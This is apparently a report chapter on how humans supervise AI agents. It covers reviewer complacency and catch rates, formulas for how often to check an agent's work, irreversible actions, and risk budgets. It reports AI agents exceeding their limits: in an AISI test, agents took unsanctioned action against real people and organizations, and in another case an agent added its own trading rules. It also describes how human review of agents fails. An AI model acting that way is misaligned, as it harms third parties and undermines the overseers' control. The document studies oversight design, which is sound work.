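### Why reviewers stop noticing

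People tend to monitor a machine less carefully when it nearly always works. Psychologists call this automation complacency. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands while doing other work is in much the same position.

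*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is the catch rate, the probability that a human check finds an error when there is one.

Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

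Real programmers might do better, because the testers had no work of their own to lose. The decline during a session is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published the results when it announced that an automated check would replace most manual approvals. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% to be reliable.

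Asking for approval more often can lower the catch rate, because each request gets less attention and a reviewer who has just seen 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next to be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, and one near the end is dangerous. If the user has to approve all 200, the testers' results suggest about a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent asks only about the ten actions that look riskiest, the user is still fresh and the catch rate is about 17%. Even if those ten include the dangerous action only 90% of the time, the overall chance of catching it is about 15%, three times as high. Asking less often would help as long as the ten included the dangerous action more than 29% of the time.

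Users seem to examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan leaves more room for disagreement, so many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors users caught. But users may also review plans more closely because a plan shows the whole task at once and comes before they are tired of approving requests.

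Many people take steps to reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study rated unnecessary requests as one of the least serious failures, but even a minor failure can change people's habits when it happens dozens of times a day.

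*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a company describes its agents as supervised but people approve requests as a formality, the agents have more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. The paper recommends testing reviewers much as Anthropic did, by inserting wrong proposals that the system will block even if the reviewer approves them. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

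A low catch rate also weakens the evidence from apparently safe runs. If a user notices only 13.6% of failures, then 100 runs without a noticed failure put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 3%/0.136, or about 22%. This is an extreme case, because many failures are discovered later, when something stops working. But a user who has stopped checking the agent's work will see a clean record even if the agent often fails, and may take that record as a reason to check even less.

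### Whether the psychology of risk applies

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people can estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task from its accuracy per step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes close, but its model uses accuracy per step to calculate when a user should check an agent's work, not what people believe about the risk. The link between the experiments on cumulative risk and the supervision of AI agents is therefore an inference.

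Someone who has only a figure for an agent's accuracy per step may misjudge its chance of completing a whole task, because nothing about AI makes the multiplication easier. But supervisors also see whole tasks succeed or fail, and someone who has watched fifty similar tasks has a fair idea of the success rate without multiplying anything. The error should matter most when supervisors move from short tasks to much longer ones, for which they have no record.

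Multiplying the pass rates of individual steps correctly can also give the wrong answer for an agent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of linked software tasks, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately. If the segments were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the chains were graded without some of the intermediate checks. Multiplying would have underestimated the published chain score by 38 points, a larger error than the 22-point overestimate from assuming that the chain score would match the segment average of 95%.

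The research on rare events probably transfers better, because its participants learned from their own outcomes, as supervisors do. The research on seat belts might too, because a permission request is about one action, just as a driver thinks about one trip. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions through its public API, which other companies' software uses to run Claude, are irreversible. Many of those are harmless, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one, but a user who approves actions one by one never sees that figure. Researchers could test whether seeing it matters by showing some users the risk of a single action and others the risk of the whole session, then comparing how many planted dangerous commands each group catches.

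## Choosing how long an AI agent works before a human check

A supervisor who knows how often an agent makes mistakes still has to decide when to check its work. The check interval is the amount of work the agent does between human checks. If the interval is too short, the supervisor wastes time checking, and if it is too long, the agent builds too much on a mistake before anyone notices.

Some errors are reversible, meaning that the agent can return to an earlier state and redo the work. For these, the best interval depends on the cost of a check (c), the chance of an error at each step (p) and the cost of redoing a step (r). A check every k steps costs c/k per step. The chance of an error in a stretch of k steps is about pk, and on average the error falls halfway through, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps at a cost of rk/2. Multiplying pk by rk/2 and dividing by the k steps in the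 stretch gives prk/2. The total is:

cost per step = c/k + prk/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/k² + pr/2, is zero, which gives:

k = √(2c/(pr))

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, redoing a step takes 2 minutes, and each step has a 1% chance of error. The best interval between checks is then √300, or about 17 steps. Each stretch has a 16% chance of containing at least one error, and checking and rework each add about 10 seconds per step.

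If the error rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the best interval rises only to about 55 steps. Checking every 170 steps would keep the chance of an error between checks at 16%, but each error would spoil about 85 steps instead of eight or nine. The total spent on checks and spoiled work would be about 70% higher than with checks every 55 steps. The check interval should therefore grow more slowly than the length of task an agent can complete. If an agent's time horizon doubles every four months because its error rate halves, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, but the best check interval grows less than threefold.

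The example also assumes that a minute of the agent's time is worth as much as a minute of the supervisor's. If the supervisor can do other work while the agent redoes a step, and values the agent's time at a tenth of their own, the best interval is again about 55 steps, even with an error rate of 1%.

### A formula from computing

J. W. Young derived the same formula in 1974 to decide how often a computer should save its progress during a long calculation. A crash loses everything since the last save, but saving also takes time. The best time between saves is √(2 × average time between failures × time per save). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. With an average of 200 minutes between failures and 3 minutes per save, the best interval is 35 minutes, or about 17 two-minute steps.

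A crash loses the work done since the last save, which averages half an interval. An agent's error spoils the work done between the error and the next check, which also averages half an interval, so the formulas match.

In 2006, J. T. Daly refined Young's formula to include the time a computer needs to recover from a failure (*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, 2013). In this example, a ten-minute recovery would lengthen the working time between saves by less than a minute. Both formulas work only if saving and recovery are short compared with the time between failures (*Optimal Checkpointing Period*, 2013). They also assume that the failure rate is constant and that every save takes the same amount of time. The failure rate of a particular system can be hard to estimate (*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations*, 2017).

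The version for agents assumes that pk is small, that the error rate is constant, and that every check finds any error and shows where the first one occurred. If the supervisor learns only that something is wrong, the agent has to redo the whole stretch. The 2 then disappears from the formula, and the best interval in the example drops from 17 steps to about 12.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this second version on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations with an error rate of about 5% per step. A program checked each stretch, and the model redid the whole stretch if it contained an error. The researchers counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would minimize the total work. The best interval therefore became four times as long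 when a check counted for 16 times as much work, consistent with a square-root relationship. However, a chain of 16 steps leaves few intervals to choose from, and the program never missed an error, unlike a human reviewer.

*When Should Users Check?* reports an experiment in which 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant checked some tasks only at the end and others at intermediate points, chosen using a model of the time needed to check, find the error, correct it and redo the work. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The experiment didn't compare different intermediate schedules, so it doesn't show whether the chosen timing was the best possible.

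*Agentic Robot* (2025) compared different intervals between checks on a robot's work, although an AI model did the checking rather than a human. On long tasks, checking every 20 steps worked as well as checking every 10 and took less time, but longer gaps reduced success.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Reading 50 steps usually takes longer than reading five. Checking less often saves only the time that is the same for every check, such as the time it takes to switch from other work. If 1 of the 3 minutes per check is fixed and the rest is reading time that grows with the number of steps, the best interval falls from 17 steps to 10. If all the time is reading time, waiting saves nothing and the supervisor might as well check every step.

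**A catch rate below one.** If each check finds an existing error with probability q, it takes an average of 1/q checks to find it. The error then survives for about k(1/q − 1/2) steps instead of k/2, and the best interval becomes:

k = √(c/(pr(1/q − 1/2)))

With a catch rate of 50%, this gives 10 steps instead of 17. The finished work still has about a 10% chance of containing an error, mostly because errors near the end get only one or two checks. If a check misses an error, the last approved version is faulty, so the agent needs to keep older versions to return to.

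This calculation assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has a fresh chance of finding it at the next check. But there may be some errors that the reviewer can't detect, however often they look. If half of all errors are like this and the reviewer always finds the rest, checks are useful only for the detectable half, and the best interval rises to about 24 steps. So the same average catch rate can justify checking more often or less often, depending on why the reviewer misses errors. If the reviewer can't detect certain errors, a different kind of check, such as an automated test, would help more than another look by the same person.

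**Checks that tire the reviewer.** Frequent requests can also reduce the share of errors a reviewer catches. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands suggested this, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns of it too. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when checking every 20 steps, but only 40% when checking every 10. An error then survives for an average of 15 steps with the longer interval and 20 with the shorter one. Checking twice as often would double the time spent on checks and leave errors in place longer. Nobody seems to have measured how the catch rate changes with the check interval, so a company would have to test this on its own reviewers.

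Agents often become less accurate during a long task, so checks should get closer together. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the best interval drops from 17 steps to 12. The model in *When Should Users Check?* gives each step its own error rate and places the checks accordingly. If the main danger is that the agent misreads the instructions, checking its plan early may help more than any later check.

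**Errors that spread.** The basic formula already assumes that the agent must redo every step after an error. The damage can grow faster than that if each wrong result feeds into several others. If it grows with the square of the time before the error is caught, the best interval between checks is inversely proportional to the cube root of the error rate instead of the square root. A tenfold fall in the error rate then makes the best interval only 2.2 times as long, instead of 3.2 times.

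*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a different approach to spreading errors and models what share of actions to leave unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed exceeds the cost of a review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, it can be best to review only some actions. Suppose the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 0.3 times the cost of a review when nearly all other actions are reviewed, and rises to 0.75 times when none are. The best policy is then to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The model is conceptual and isn't estimated from data.

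**Agents that repair their own mistakes.** If an agent repairs some errors before they cause rework, only the errors it doesn't repair should count towards p. With the rough repair rates given earlier (72% for software agents and 19% for computer-use agents), the best interval would rise from 17 steps to 33 for software agents but only to 19 for computer-use agents. An agent that asks for help when it gets stuck still needs scheduled checks, because it can ask only about problems it recognizes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that scheduled reviews can find problems the agent has missed.

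### Harm that nobody can reverse

If an agent sends money to a fraudster, a check 17 steps later doesn't recover the money. An irreversible loss of size L adds pL to the expected loss per step, however often a human checks. A later check may stop the agent from repeating the mistake, but only approval before the action can prevent the first loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. That seems too strict. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs £50, and a reviewer catches 80% of such mistakes. Reviewing each email saves 4p on average, which is less than the reviewer's time is worth. At the same rates, reviewing a £100,000 payment saves £80 on average if a mistake would lose the full amount. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) is more flexible.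 It recommends an explicit rule for each of transfers, deletions and messages, but the kind of oversight can differ between them.

A person who approves actions one at a time can still miss how much risk has built up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop for human authorization once the total reaches a limit. This would interrupt a long series of small commitments. But the agent adds the score after acting, so with a limit of 1, the budget alone wouldn't stop a first action that scored 1. Checking before each action whether it would bring the total to the limit would fix this. The score also doesn't account for how likely or how bad the harm is.

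### Dividing a risk limit over many runs

A risk limit that seems strict for one run can be far too loose for a company that starts thousands. If the company accepts a 1% chance per year of a particular irreversible accident and starts 10,000 runs a year, each run can carry a risk of only one in a million. Dividing the yearly limit by the number of runs keeps the company within that limit even if the runs aren't independent, because the cumulative risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. The yearly limit also has to cover the whole company, because if ten departments each accept a 1% risk, the total could reach 10%.

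*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Relaxing approval this way works well for common errors, which soon show up in an agent's record. But showing from the record alone that an agent fails in no more than one in a million runs would take about three million safe runs. A company can't wait for that evidence, so it has to limit what the agent can do.

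A moderate risk per run adds up quickly. In a cyber security test by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, August 2026). At that rate, the chance of this happening at least once in ten runs is 1 − (112/122)¹⁰, or 57%.

The average combines models with very different rates. Nine of the affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 44 runs that used the other five models were affected. The same calculation gives a 90% chance of at least one affected run in ten for Mythos 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation also assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

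These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards that the developers normally use. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible within the rules. These configurations weren't commercially available, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm.

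The incident does show the difference between checking after an action and checking before it. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it three days later. In the most serious case, the agent needed a person outside the institute to approve its change, and that person refused.

### How much checking is too much

For reversible work, checking too often adds overhead. In the first example, checking every 7 steps creates 44% more overhead than checking every 17, while checking every 27 creates only 10% more. So a supervisor who is unsure between two intervals often loses less by choosing the longer one, provided that the errors are reversible and the agent is about as accurate as the supervisor thinks.

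People may also check too often because they overestimate the risk, for instance by multiplying the error rate by the number of steps or forgetting that the agent can repair some mistakes. But in the formula, the total cost is not very sensitive to a wrong error rate. Overestimating the rate fourfold halves the interval and raises the total cost by 25%, and underestimating it fourfold doubles the interval and raises the total cost by about the same amount.

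Frequent checks are most useful when the supervisor doesn't yet know the agent's error rate, because checks are also how people measure it. They also matter when an agent changes its own rules, since a bad rule can affect every later decision. *AllPath* (2026) describes an agent that traded in a simulated account and, for a time, could revise its trading rules without approval. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added. This suggests that the operator would have rejected many of them at the start, though one person's decisions don't prove that all 11 were harmful.

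It helps to set the interval between checks in advance, much as a driver can decide once to wear a seat belt on every trip. Otherwise, a few good results may tempt the supervisor to keep postponing the next check.

### Showing people the calculated risk

Software could calculate the cumulative risk of an agent's session and show it to the supervisor. An aviation experiment suggests this might help, but only if the figure is accurate. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, analysed decisions by 324 students who used weather radar images to judge whether a flight path was safe. A path was unsafe if it would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at any point in the next 45 minutes.

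One group saw only the radar images. The other three also saw an estimate of the chance of coming too close at least once, and the accuracy of that estimate varied by group. Parmar and Thomas used the Brier score to measure how well the students' confidence matched the outcomes. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

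| Risk figure on display | Score of the figure itself | Students' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 |
| As accurate as current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| More accurate | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Far more accurate | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The students scored better when the figure was more accurate, but a figure as accurate as current forecasts helped only a little. In all three groups given a figure, the students would have scored better by repeating it. They had to learn how accurate it was from feedback.

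The experiment can't show whether a cumulative figure works better than other kinds of figure, because no group saw the risk for each part of the flight separately. The participants were students, not pilots, doing a simplified task, and half of the flight paths were unsafe. An AI agent's supervisor may be watching for something that happens once in thousands of runs, which gives them far less feedback to learn from. Even an accurate cumulative figure for an agent would need to separate reversible errors from irreversible ones, because they call for different checks.

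### A coding task and a payment task

Suppose a company uses one agent to write software and another to pay suppliers. The coding agent works on a separate copy of the program for 200 steps, with the same 1% error rate and the same time per check and per redone step as before. Checking every 17 steps takes about 35 minutes in total, and the agent spends about 34 minutes redoing work. With a single check at the end, the agent would redo an average of 114 steps, which takes nearly four hours. It could also make new mistakes while redoing them.

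The payment agent makes 1,000 payments a year. Without human review, 0.1% of them would go irreversibly to the wrong account, so the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 63%. The company will accept a 1% chance, so the risk per payment must be no more than one in 100,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong payments before they go out reduces the yearly risk to about 10%. A second reviewer who independently catches 90% of the rest reduces it to 1%.

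| | Coding task | Payment task |
|---|---|---|
| When to check | Every 17 steps | Before every payment |
| Purpose of the check | To limit rework | To prevent the loss |
| Reviewers per check | One | Two |
| If the agent's errors become ten times rarer | Check every 55 steps | Check before every payment, with one reviewer |

The second reviewer may be less careful after seeing the first one's approval. If they catch only half of the remaining errors, the yearly risk is about 5%, five times the limit. The company could reduce this risk by letting the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list. It could also hold each payment for a day so that staff can still cancel it. One daily review of about four payments could then replace the separate approvals, if it caught enough of the errors.
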